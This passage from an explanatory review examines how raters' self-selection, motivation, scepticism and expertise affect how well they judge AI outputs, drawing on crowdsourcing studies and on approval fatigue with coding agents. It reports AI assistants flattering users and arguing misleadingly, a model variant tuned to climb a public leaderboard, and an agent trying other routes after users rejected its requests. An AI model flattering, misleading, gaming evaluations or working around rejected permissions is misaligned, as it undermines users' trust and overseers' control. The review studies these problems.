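Here p is a person's probability of taking part, y is the score that person would give, and cov is their covariance, which is positive when people who would give high scores are also more likely to take part. Without payment, the covariance is 0.216 and the average probability of taking part is 0.14, which gives the error of about 1.5 points. Inviting ten times as many people on the same terms would not reduce this error, but it would make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. If interest is unrelated to the score, the covariance is zero and self-selection causes no such error.

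Adjusting for known differences between volunteers and the public may not be enough. *Selection in Surveys* describes a survey about work in which researchers could check official records for everyone, including people who did not respond. Participants and nonparticipants differed greatly in their position in the labour market, even after adjusting for observable characteristics.

The same work uses randomly assigned incentives to detect this kind of bias. In the invented example, the developer could offer the payment to a random half of the people invited. The average score would be 7.1 in the unpaid half and 6.0 in the paid half. Because the offer was random, this gap would suggest that willingness to take part is related to people's opinions, unless the money itself changed how people scored. The developer would not need any information about the people who didn't take part.

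Another option is to keep the topic out of the invitation. Keusch cites research in which people's interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influenced whether they opened it. Gummer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a survey with political content got more responses when the invitation did not mention politics. An advertisement for "rating chatbot answers" should therefore attract a more mixed group than one for "rating medical answers". But people who find the topic boring may still leave once they discover it. In political surveys that question the same people repeatedly, those with little interest in politics are more likely to drop out.

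### Why volunteers come, and how much attention they pay

*Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2017) examined 7,674 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments for feedback about themselves instead of money. In one experiment, people rated the look of websites. Another measured their style of thinking by asking them to pick related pairs from groups of three words, and another tested their colour vision.

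At the start, participants rated how strongly each of five motives applied to them: boredom, fun, comparing themselves with others, learning about themselves, and helping science. The motives were only weakly related to one another, and most people had several. The table shows how boredom and the wish to help science related to three signs of low effort.

| Sign of low effort | Share of participants | Odds ratio per point of boredom | Odds ratio per point of wanting to help science |
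|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a hidden instruction | 92% | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Gave the same answer to all four closing questions | 10% | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Dropped out | About 20% | 1.06 | 0.85 |

An odds ratio of 1.44 means that each extra point on the five-point boredom scale multiplies the odds of missing the instruction (the chance of missing it divided by the chance of following it) by 1.44. For someone with the average 7.6% chance of following the instruction, one more point of boredom would reduce that chance to about 5.4%. The effects on dropping out were smaller. If someone has a 20% chance of dropping out, an extra point of boredom raises it to about 21%, and an extra point of wanting to help science lowers it to between 17% and 18%. After the researchers adjusted for age and gender, only the wish to help science still predicted who stayed. Bored participants tended to be younger, which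 may explain part of the original link between boredom and dropping out.

The measures of attention are crude. The hidden instruction, in the consent form, was to click on the last word of a sentence. The researchers added it partway through, so only 1,999 people were tested, and nearly all of them missed it. Someone who skips a consent form may still read the task carefully. The four closing questions asked whether the task had been fun, boring, interesting and enjoyable. Jun and colleagues treated four identical answers as careless, but someone who felt neutral could honestly choose the middle of the scale each time.

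Boredom had almost no relationship with performance on the only task that had right answers, a colour test in which participants identified the orientation of 84 images. Those who came for fun, to compare themselves with others or to help science were slightly more accurate, with standardised effects of 0.06 to 0.08. Judging by the other figures in the paper, a volunteer whose wish to help science was one standard deviation above average would get less than one extra image right. People who had followed the hidden instruction averaged 57.4 correct answers, against 55.2 for the rest.

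In the website experiment, people rated each site twice, and those who wanted to compare themselves with others were slightly less consistent. No other motive affected consistency, and none of the motives affected the thinking-style scores.

Different experiments also attracted people with different motives. Each extra point in people's rating of their wish to learn about themselves multiplied their odds of having chosen the thinking-style experiment by 1.64 and the colour test by 0.71. People who came for fun were more likely to choose the colour test, which promised to guess their age. The groups still overlapped a great deal. The average rating for wanting to learn about oneself was 4.5 in the thinking-style experiment, compared with 4.0 and 4.1 in the others.

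### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

Volunteers for the Planet Hunters project look for planets around distant stars by marking what look like dips in graphs of the stars' brightness. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. The volunteers have found several planets that automated methods had missed.

For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave 356 Mechanical Turk workers graphs that the volunteers had already examined. Some of the graphs contained simulated dips whose locations the researchers knew. Workers received a fixed amount per graph, per dip marked or per minute, regardless of accuracy. Each payment method came to about $5 an hour.

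| Group | Share of marks that were real dips | Share of real dips found |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Paid per graph | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Paid per dip marked | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Volunteers found slightly more of the dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute raised fewer false alarms. Overall, modestly paid workers with only a short tutorial did about as well as people who volunteered out of interest in astronomy.

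The volunteers' advantage was on difficult graphs, where the dips were shallow compared with the random variation in brightness. On the hardest graphs, volunteers marked dips more accurately than workers paid per graph or per dip, and found far more dips than workers paid per graph. On the easiest graphs, they marked dips less accurately than workers paid per graph or per minute. Satisficing theory predicts that motivation matters most when a task is hard, which fits the results for the difficult graphs but doesn't explain why volunteers did worse on the easy ones.

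The mixture of volunteers might explain both results. Some visited Planet Hunters once, while others were committed amateur astronomers who wrote their own software to analyse the data. Casual visitors may have made many of the mistakes on easy graphs, and experienced amateurs may have found many of the difficult dips. If so, knowledge and practice, as well as interest, could account for the success on hard graphs. Mao and colleagues report results only for the volunteers as a group. The volunteers also used a somewhat different interface and tutorial, so small differences between the groups may not mean much.

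The paid workers also selected themselves, since they could stop whenever they liked. Many said they stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. One feared that the researchers would reject the whole task because of misunderstood instructions. If such doubts are justified, the labels improve when these workers leave. But a developer may also lose careful workers who underestimate themselves and keep overconfident ones.

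### Enjoyment and shared goals

Volunteers often say they want to contribute to something useful. In a survey of nearly 11,000 volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a project for classifying galaxies, Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) found that the main motive was to contribute to scientific research.

*Scientists@Home* (Nov, Arazy and Anderson, 2014) compared this motive with enjoyment. The researchers surveyed volunteers on Stardust@home, who must pass a test before they start searching images from a NASA spacecraft for the tracks of tiny dust particles. The researchers then followed 69 of the volunteers for a year. On average, these volunteers found 67% of the tracks in their images.

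Volunteers who cared more about the project's goals found more of the tracks (a correlation of 0.38). Enjoyment was almost uncorrelated with the share of tracks found (−0.02) but was correlated with plans to contribute more (0.45). Nov and colleagues suggest that enjoyment brings people to a project but may not keep them working carefully through the tedious parts, such as looking at images that contain no dust particles.

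With 69 people, the true correlation between shared goals and quality could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The quality measure also doesn't count false alarms, so someone who reported a track in every image would get a perfect score. People who care about a project may be more eager to find something, which would raise their score even if they were no better at telling tracks from scratches. The project deducted points for wrong answers on its public scoreboard, which probably discouraged people from reporting tracks too readily.

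### What happens when volunteers get more information

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, tested whether a project's description affects volunteers' work. They randomly divided 3,300 volunteers from Zooniverse, a website that hosts many projects like Planet Hunters, into three groups. Each group received an email linking to a different page for the same project. The task was to answer six yes-or-no questions about photographs of land in northern Kenya, such as whether they showed trees, shrubs or animals.

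One page gave only the basic description. A second added that the work would help advance crowd science and machine-learning algorithms, and a third added that volunteers would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. These additions were only about a sentence long in the email and in each part of the page. 197 people took part, with similar numbers in each group.

Lyons and Zhang counted a photograph as correct only if all six answers were right. They checked answers against their own and those of the local herders who had taken the photographs, leaving out questions on which these disagreed. Volunteers who saw the basic page got 35% of photographs right, compared with 49% for those who read about the purpose and 45% for those who read about saving the researchers' time. The last difference could be due to chance. If mistakes on the six questions were independent, 35%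 and 49% would correspond to getting about 84% and 89% of individual answers right, a modest improvement per question.

Volunteers who got more information classified fewer photographs. Those given the basic page classified more than twice as many as those who read about saving time, although people in all three groups spent about the same total time on the project. The number of photographs classified correctly did not differ significantly between the groups.

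For AI training data, the smaller set could still be better. Suppose one volunteer labels 40 items, another labels 28, and each gets 14 right. The first has supplied 26 wrong labels and the second 14. A model will learn from the wrong labels too, unless the developer can identify them.

The extra sentence may have made volunteers more careful, or it may have changed who took part. The researchers couldn't separate these effects because they could not observe people who read the description and left. Fewer than half of the participants answered a questionnaire, but their answers suggest that selection played some part. Volunteers on the basic page said they spent seven to ten hours a month on Zooniverse, compared with three to six for those who read about saving time, and they were more likely to have worked in science. The page with the least accurate work therefore seems to have attracted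 some very committed volunteers, who may have been used to working quickly.

### Rewards and slogans as filters

Even rewards of equal value attract different people. Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016), in *You Get Who You Pay for*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to think of uses for everyday objects. In one experiment, 83 workers chose between a fixed 25 cents and a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $25, which is worth the same on average. The 36% who chose the lottery were more willing to take risks and placed more value on new experiences. Another 82 workers could take the 25 cents or have it donated to charity. Those who chose the donation cared more about other people's welfare. They were also older (42 on average, compared with 34), and 79% were women, compared with 53% of those who kept the money.

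People who chose the lottery had more ideas (6.5 on average, against 5.7), and judges rated their ideas more original. People who chose the donation did about as well as those who took the fixed payment. A reward that attracts adventurous people may therefore suit brainstorming, but these results give no reason to think such people would be better at checking a chatbot's facts. In a larger experiment, where each of 809 workers saw only one offer, the difference in originality disappeared.

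That experiment also compared paid and unpaid work. After workers had done one brainstorming task for money, the researchers offered them another for a fixed payment, a lottery ticket, a donation or nothing. Workers had to list at least five ideas and could add up to five more. Those who accepted a fixed payment added about half to two-thirds as many extra ideas as those who worked for nothing, but the two groups' ideas were equally original and practical. The people who accepted without a reward were probably those who liked brainstorming, so they did more of it.

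Aksoy and Nevo (2025) studied the lowest pay that participants on Prolific would accept and found that the payment offered for a study significantly affects who takes part. A low rate could fill a rating project with both people who love the subject and people who have few other ways to earn money. These groups accept the work for very different reasons and might rate differently.

Recruitment slogans can also affect who volunteers. In *Framing Effect*, August, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) randomly varied the slogans for five LabintheWild experiments and recorded which ones 2,670 people chose. Slogans that promised people a comparison with others or new knowledge about themselves attracted up to 9% more people than slogans about supporting science, but the ones promising self-knowledge also attracted more people who were bored. Participants' age and gender did not differ significantly between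 slogans, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the change in the sample.

A slogan that works on one website may fail on another. August and colleagues describe an experiment on Zooniverse in which messages about contributing to science attracted almost twice as many new volunteers as messages about joining a community. Visitors to LabintheWild are used to getting feedback about themselves, while Zooniverse mainly offers a chance to help researchers. August and colleagues recommend using several slogans in turn to attract people with different motives. A project that needs raters for chatbot answers could alternate between "Help make AI safer" and "How good are you at spotting AI mistakes?" The first would probably attract more people who worry about AI, and the second more people who enjoy a challenge.

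### Volunteers who rate AI systems

Volunteers have also built training data for chatbots. In 2023, Andreas Köpf and colleagues published *OpenAssistant Conversations*, a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of the conversations, rated messages and ranked alternative replies, so self-selection affected the questions and answers as well as the ratings.

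About 89% of the contributors whose details the researchers report identified as male, and their median age was 26. The researchers also warned that the most active volunteers had contributed more of the data, so their values and interests carried extra weight. A few very active workers also distorted the averages in Kazai's experiment. Giving each rater equal weight would solve this problem but would not bring in the women and older people who never joined.

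The people who vote on Arena, a public website for comparing chatbot answers, are self-selected. They choose whether to visit, what to ask and whether to vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues wrote that they expected the site's users to be mainly AI hobbyists and researchers. For most of the site's history, people could vote without creating an account, so their votes provide little information about their age, occupation or knowledge.

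The visitors' votes are far from random. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same comparisons, using a search engine to check the facts. The students agreed with the visitors in 72% to 83% of cases, and with each other in about 80% to 90%. But the sampled comparisons paired GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models, with weaker models. Agreement is probably lower when two leading models give similarly good answers, and those comparisons decide the top of the ranking.

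Voters also share preferences that averaging can't remove. In 2024, Arena's operators found that longer answers and heavier formatting won more votes, and that adjusting for this changed the ranking. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model optimised for conversation, and it reached second place. The public version later entered the ranking in 32nd place. Style might explain much of this gap, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

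Open voting also lets in people who care about the result for the wrong reasons, such as a developer's employees or fans. Rui Min and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on the ranking using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's position. Such voters would be highly motivated and might read every answer closely to work out which model had written it.

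## Do engaged reviewers catch more of an AI system's errors?

People often check AI systems one output at a time. A doctor reads a drafted reply to a patient, or a programmer reads a command proposed by an AI agent, and either accepts or rejects it. Interest in the work should help reviewers notice errors. But reviewers can also catch more errors just by rejecting more outputs, good and bad alike, and counting only the errors they catch would mistake this for skill.

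### Discernment and suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two ways of catching more errors. It assumes that each output seems more or less likely to be wrong, and that the reviewer rejects it when that likelihood passes a threshold. Wrong outputs tend to seem more likely to be wrong than correct ones do, but some correct outputs seem worse than some wrong ones. Discernment is how far apart wrong and correct outputs seem on average, and suspicion is how low the reviewer sets the threshold.

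*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, or one minus undercorrection. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, or overcorrection. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The measure d′ is 0 for a reviewer who guesses and rises with better discernment. The other measure, c, is 0 for a neutral reviewer, negative for a suspicious one and positive for a trusting one.

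The table compares two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −0.51 |
| Errors caught | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 196 of 980 | 392 of 980 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 7.5% | 4.4% |

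B catches two more errors than A but is slightly worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If A became suspicious enough to catch 90% of the errors too, A would reject about 337 correct outputs, 55 fewer than B. At their current levels of suspicion, B catches the two extra errors but raises 196 more false alarms, so B is still the better choice if missing an error does more than 98 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a tenfold overdose but not for a misspelt name.

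Measuring one person's discernment takes many items. A reviewer who catches every error has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, and doing the same for false alarms. In the emissions experiment, where four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a perfect worker would get a hit rate of 4.5/5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/4, for a d′ of about 2.4. A single mistake would change this score a great deal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends combining several tests. It also recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors, because a reviewer who is suspicious of everything would score well on a test that counts only hits.

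Engagement should mainly increase d′, because a reviewer who reads closely has more information to judge from. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly lists poor attention, motivation and training as reasons why people fail to notice signs of trouble. Distrust of AI should mainly lower the threshold, though it could also increase d′ if it makes people check more carefully.

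### Sceptics in the emissions experiment

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, each of the 2,784 workers checked ten figures, one at a time. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, whether workers had to supply the right figure when they rejected one, and whether they could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth. The correction requirement and the bonus each applied to half of the workers.

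Some of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. The more sceptical half of this group missed fewer errors and were more accurate than the half who liked AI, but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes still predicted missed errors and accuracy after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. Beck and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics.

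However, the sceptics may have been more suspicious without being more discerning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection to AI models that check recommendations, points out that an accuracy score cannot separate the two. Suspicion pays off when most outputs are wrong, as they were in this experiment. Take two invented reviewers with the same d′ of 1, one suspicious (c = −0.3) and one trusting (c = 0.3):

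| | Suspicious reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 79% | 58% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 42% | 21% |
| Accuracy when 4 in 7 outputs are wrong | 70% | 67% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 50 outputs is wrong | 58% | 78% |

The suspicious reviewer does slightly better under the experiment's conditions but much worse when errors are rare. Beck and colleagues report both kinds of mistake but not d′, so the sceptics' higher accuracy does not show that they were better at recognising errors. Sceptics hired to check a system that is usually right could be less accurate overall, though they would probably still miss fewer errors.

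The attitude scores are also limited because they cover only 1,230 people, as fewer survey respondents than expected returned for the task. The workers who filled the remaining places performed much like the people who favoured AI. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. For example, people who are good at reading tables may notice more AI mistakes in daily life and become sceptical as a result. Doubt about AI is also different from interest in a subject, since someone can distrust chatbots and still find carbon accounting tedious.

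*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), by contrast, found that people's beliefs about AI were related to how often they asked for its advice, but their reliance on the advice was largely unrelated to their attitudes, habits of using AI or education. Participants could choose when to ask, so sceptics could avoid the advice instead of rejecting it. Participants also reported their attitudes after the task, so the task could have influenced their answers.

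Knowledge had a clearer effect in the emissions experiment, where workers caught most digit errors but missed most of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one accurate figure, which required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. More suspicion would have helped workers catch the errors they missed, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

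Workers who had to supply a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. In a simple comparison, they were slightly more accurate than the others (68% against 66%), but the regression showed no change in accuracy. The requirement seems to have affected their willingness to reject a figure more than their ability to tell whether it was wrong. Some probably let doubtful figures pass to avoid the extra work, and others may have looked for a replacement and realised that the original was right. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people check the figures and supply the replacements, so that rejecting a figure takes no more effort than accepting it.

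The bonus had no clear effect on any measure. Only one worker in ten could win it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence, on top of basic pay of £1.95. This result is weak evidence about larger or more attainable bonuses, which have improved other kinds of work. Beck and colleagues also suspect that many workers were already trying hard. Some had written to the researchers to say that the task itself motivated them.

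### People who enjoy thinking

Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition". It resembles intrinsic motivation more than scepticism does, though it is not tied to a particular subject. If engagement protects reviewers from an AI system's mistakes, people with a high need for cognition should follow its bad advice less often.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. To make them think first, others had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds.

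Workers without AI picked the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 56% to 57% for those who saw suggestions. But on the questions where the AI was wrong, workers without AI were right 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw suggestions immediately and 27% for those who used the designs that encouraged thinking. The next table splits the workers who saw suggestions at the median score on a four-item need-for-cognition questionnaire.

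| | High need for cognition, immediate | Low need for cognition, immediate | High need for cognition, think first | Low need for cognition, think first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 45% | 68% | 44% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 8% | 9% | 29% | 26% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | 77% | 50% | 57% | 37% |
| AI wrong: made another mistake | 16% | 38% | 15% | 39% |

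People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, did much better overall. But when the AI was wrong, they were no better at finding the right ingredient, and they followed its mistakes more often. The averages imply that when suggestions appeared immediately, this group accepted about 85% of the correct ones and 77% of the wrong ones, while the others accepted about 57% and 50%. Neither group distinguished much between correct and wrong suggestions, and the group with a high need for cognition mostly accepted more of both.

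Accepting more of the AI's advice was reasonable, because the AI was right more often than people working alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking with signal detection, confirms that a tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. Many of the workers who enjoyed thinking less chose an ingredient that was neither the right one nor the one the AI suggested, and some may have ignored the advice altogether, so their lower rate of over-reliance is not a sign of better checking.

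Having to think first seems to have improved people's ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones more if they enjoyed thinking. By the same estimate, those people accepted about 81% of correct suggestions and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 50% and 37% for the others. But they liked and trusted the designs that made them think first less than those that showed suggestions immediately, while the others had no clear preference. A developer who wants reviewers to enjoy their work might therefore be tempted to remove the step that helps them notice mistakes. The experiment used only one low-stakes task.

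Later research is more favourable to people who enjoy thinking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Across three experiments, students who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were, on average, persuaded about four percentage points less.

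This shows greater resistance to persuasion, but not necessarily better judgment. The researchers adjusted for whether the assistant was arguing for the truth, but did not report whether the students who enjoyed thinking resisted false arguments more than true ones. The link was clear for changes of confidence, but only marginally significant for changes of answer after they corrected for the number of traits tested. Still, following and answering an argument takes effort, so it makes sense that people who dislike such effort would give in sooner.

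*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people with a high need for cognition were less likely to hand a question over to an AI assistant and did better when working without it. Someone who has tried to solve a problem may be better able to judge an AI's answer, but the study measured people's own performance, not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

### Learning that an AI is unreliable

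Beck and colleagues found little sign that reviewers become more careful as they see mistakes. The first three figures made almost no difference to how workers treated the rest, though the researchers had expected them to. Workers who started with three errors rejected slightly more correct figures afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody told them which of their judgments were right, so some may not have realised that the AI had made three mistakes in a row.

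Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback matters. In one experiment, the assistant argued for either the correct or the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others did not. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

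| The assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Among students who received no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. During the first four conversations, the assistant changed these students' minds less often when it was wrong (48%) than when it was right (81%). They seem to have rejected some individual claims without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

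Even feedback did not always make people cautious enough. In another experiment, the students ended with a question they had been unsure about. Those who had learned that the assistant was wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded 61% of them. The students earned nothing for correct answers, and people with more at stake might have resisted more.

*Motivation Matters* describes an experiment on Prolific in which people solved a pipe maze with AI hints. The researchers obscured parts of the screen and tracked the mouse to see what participants looked at. They expected participants to check the hints more carefully after learning that the AI had made errors, but they did not. The researchers attributed this to a lack of intrinsic motivation and attention, which they concluded had compromised their data even though they had selected participants carefully.

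Low motivation is a plausible explanation, but the researchers arrived at it only when they analysed the results. They could have tested it by giving some participants a more interesting game or a reward for avoiding bad hints. Participants may also have decided that checking a hint took as much work as solving the maze themselves. The result does suggest that warnings affect trust and checking differently. Feedback made Jones's students less willing to accept advice, and that change took no effort, whereas checking a hint in the maze required extra work.

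### Confident wording

An AI system's tone can also shift a reviewer's threshold for marking errors. In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models of the time. They had told the models to sound authoritative in some answers and unsure in others. For comparison, they carefully labelled a sample of the answers themselves.

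The workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Workers thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, partly because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertive answers also tended to receive higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68).

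Carelessness does not explain these results well. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a real answer with one written for a different question, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. A quick reading is enough to notice that an answer is off topic, while finding a factual error may require looking something up. Workers also tended to mark the misplaced answers as factually wrong, even though the facts in them were no worse. Their general opinion of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged each quality.

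Those models are several generations old, and researchers have since moved on to studying how models persuade people in conversation. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that flattered the student in its first message was more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly the student disagreed at the start. Flattery was not assigned at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5, the newer of the two models, flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, but it made misleading statements more often when arguing for a wrong answer.

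False arguments persuaded unsure people about as well as true ones did. When people were 50% confident in their own answer, arguing for the truth had an advantage of about one percentage point. At 90% confidence the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because confident people who were right were harder to persuade. But confidence is a poor guide to who should resist persuasion, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

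This confidence could come from knowledge, but students who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability were just as easy for the assistant to persuade, even though they answered more questions correctly at the start. Only 3% of the self-ratings were at the advanced level, so these experiments can't show how experts would have responded.

### Experts who check AI-written work

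Professional experience doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In a simulation, primary care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients sent more than a third of the erroneous drafts unedited, although they were qualified to recognise the errors. The simulation had no comparison group of laypeople and no count of good drafts that the doctors changed, so it can't show how much their expertise helped.

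In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews written by AI. Some of the reviews made claims about a paper's code. In a comment on one such claim, an expert wrote, "I didn't manually go through the code to verify the claim". According to other comments on the same paper, the expert used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check. An AI agent may well be better than a busy scientist at finding a fault in thousands of lines of code, but if the agent and the AI reviewer make the same mistake, the expert's approval adds no protection against it.

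In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners with an average of seven years' experience reviewed four short code files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as AI-generated and rotated the labels between participants. The reviewers spent more time looking at a section when it had the label, up to 60% more for complex code.

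Their eye movements suggest they did not read these sections more thoroughly. Short jumps between points usually indicate close reading and long jumps indicate scanning, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Twenty of the 32 reviewers also said they had used the same criteria for both. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many each reviewer found, and they told reviewers their performance would not be assessed. The study therefore shows that suspicion can attract reviewers' attention, but not that the extra attention helps them find errors.

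AI can also change what experts look for by reviewing the code first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found a greater number of minor problems than developers without such reviews, but not of serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. Counting errors without regard to severity would have made this look like an improvement. The developers apparently focused on the problems the AI had flagged, which left less time to look for others.

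Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives broader evidence on expertise, from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. It also judged whether the session had succeeded and looked for firm evidence, such as passed tests. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success.

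Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work, estimated value and subject, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The expertise rating is a bigger problem, because the model based it partly on whether the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. Someone who caught several mistakes would have been rated more expert for doing so, and the result can't show that prior knowledge helped people catch them. Users' professions mattered less than their expertise at the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

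None of these studies counted both the planted faults that experienced and inexperienced reviewers caught in AI-written code and the false alarms they raised. Those counts would be the most useful evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers handle AI-written contributions, calls for controlled experiments on over-reliance and fatigue among reviewers, especially junior ones.

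### Approval out of habit

Before an AI agent deletes a file or runs a program, it may ask the user for permission, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read these requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 105 of them, weak review by users was a contributing factor, and in 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval.

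Better motivation would not have solved every case, because 31 reports involved requests that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell a safe script from a dangerous one, so even a very interested reviewer would have a d′ near zero unless they opened the file.

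Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of such approvals. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

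The decline looks like fatigue, but the results don't show whether testers stopped noticing danger or became readier to approve commands, because Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless ones. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands at first, which is the rate at which Claude Code's users reject permission requests in general. If that rate stayed the same, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which would mean that the testers had largely stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If it dropped to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and only their threshold for rejecting a command rose. Testers whose sessions contained many requests may also have differed from the rest. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it published the test in support of replacing manual approval with its own automatic check.

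People seem to approve more as they gain experience. The Decoder, citing earlier research by Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises as they use it more. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may be tired of the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. One practitioner rejected several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and it was unclear whether it was still staying within the intended limit. After a few such experiences, even a conscientious user may see little point in rejecting requests.

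However, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A plan concerns what the user wants to achieve, comes up less often, and takes longer to read than a single command, so users may care more about it and examine it more closely. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, since there are many ways to misunderstand what someone wants, while most individual commands are harmless.

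The difference could also depend on whose project it is. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a dangerous command couldn't harm their own work. People might be more careful with a project they had spent months on, but they might also be in more of a hurry to finish it. An experiment could test this by planting the same dangerous commands in participants' own projects and in other people's projects. It would also need to count the harmless commands participants rejected.

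## Are raters who know and care about a subject more biased?

People who care about a subject may read more carefully, but they usually have opinions about it as well. Either could change how they rate an AI system's answers. The argument that interest leads to bias has four steps:

1. People who are interested in a subject learn more about it.
2. They also form commitments, such as a favourite theory, a political side or a career in the field.
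3. Their knowledge helps them tell good answers from bad ones.
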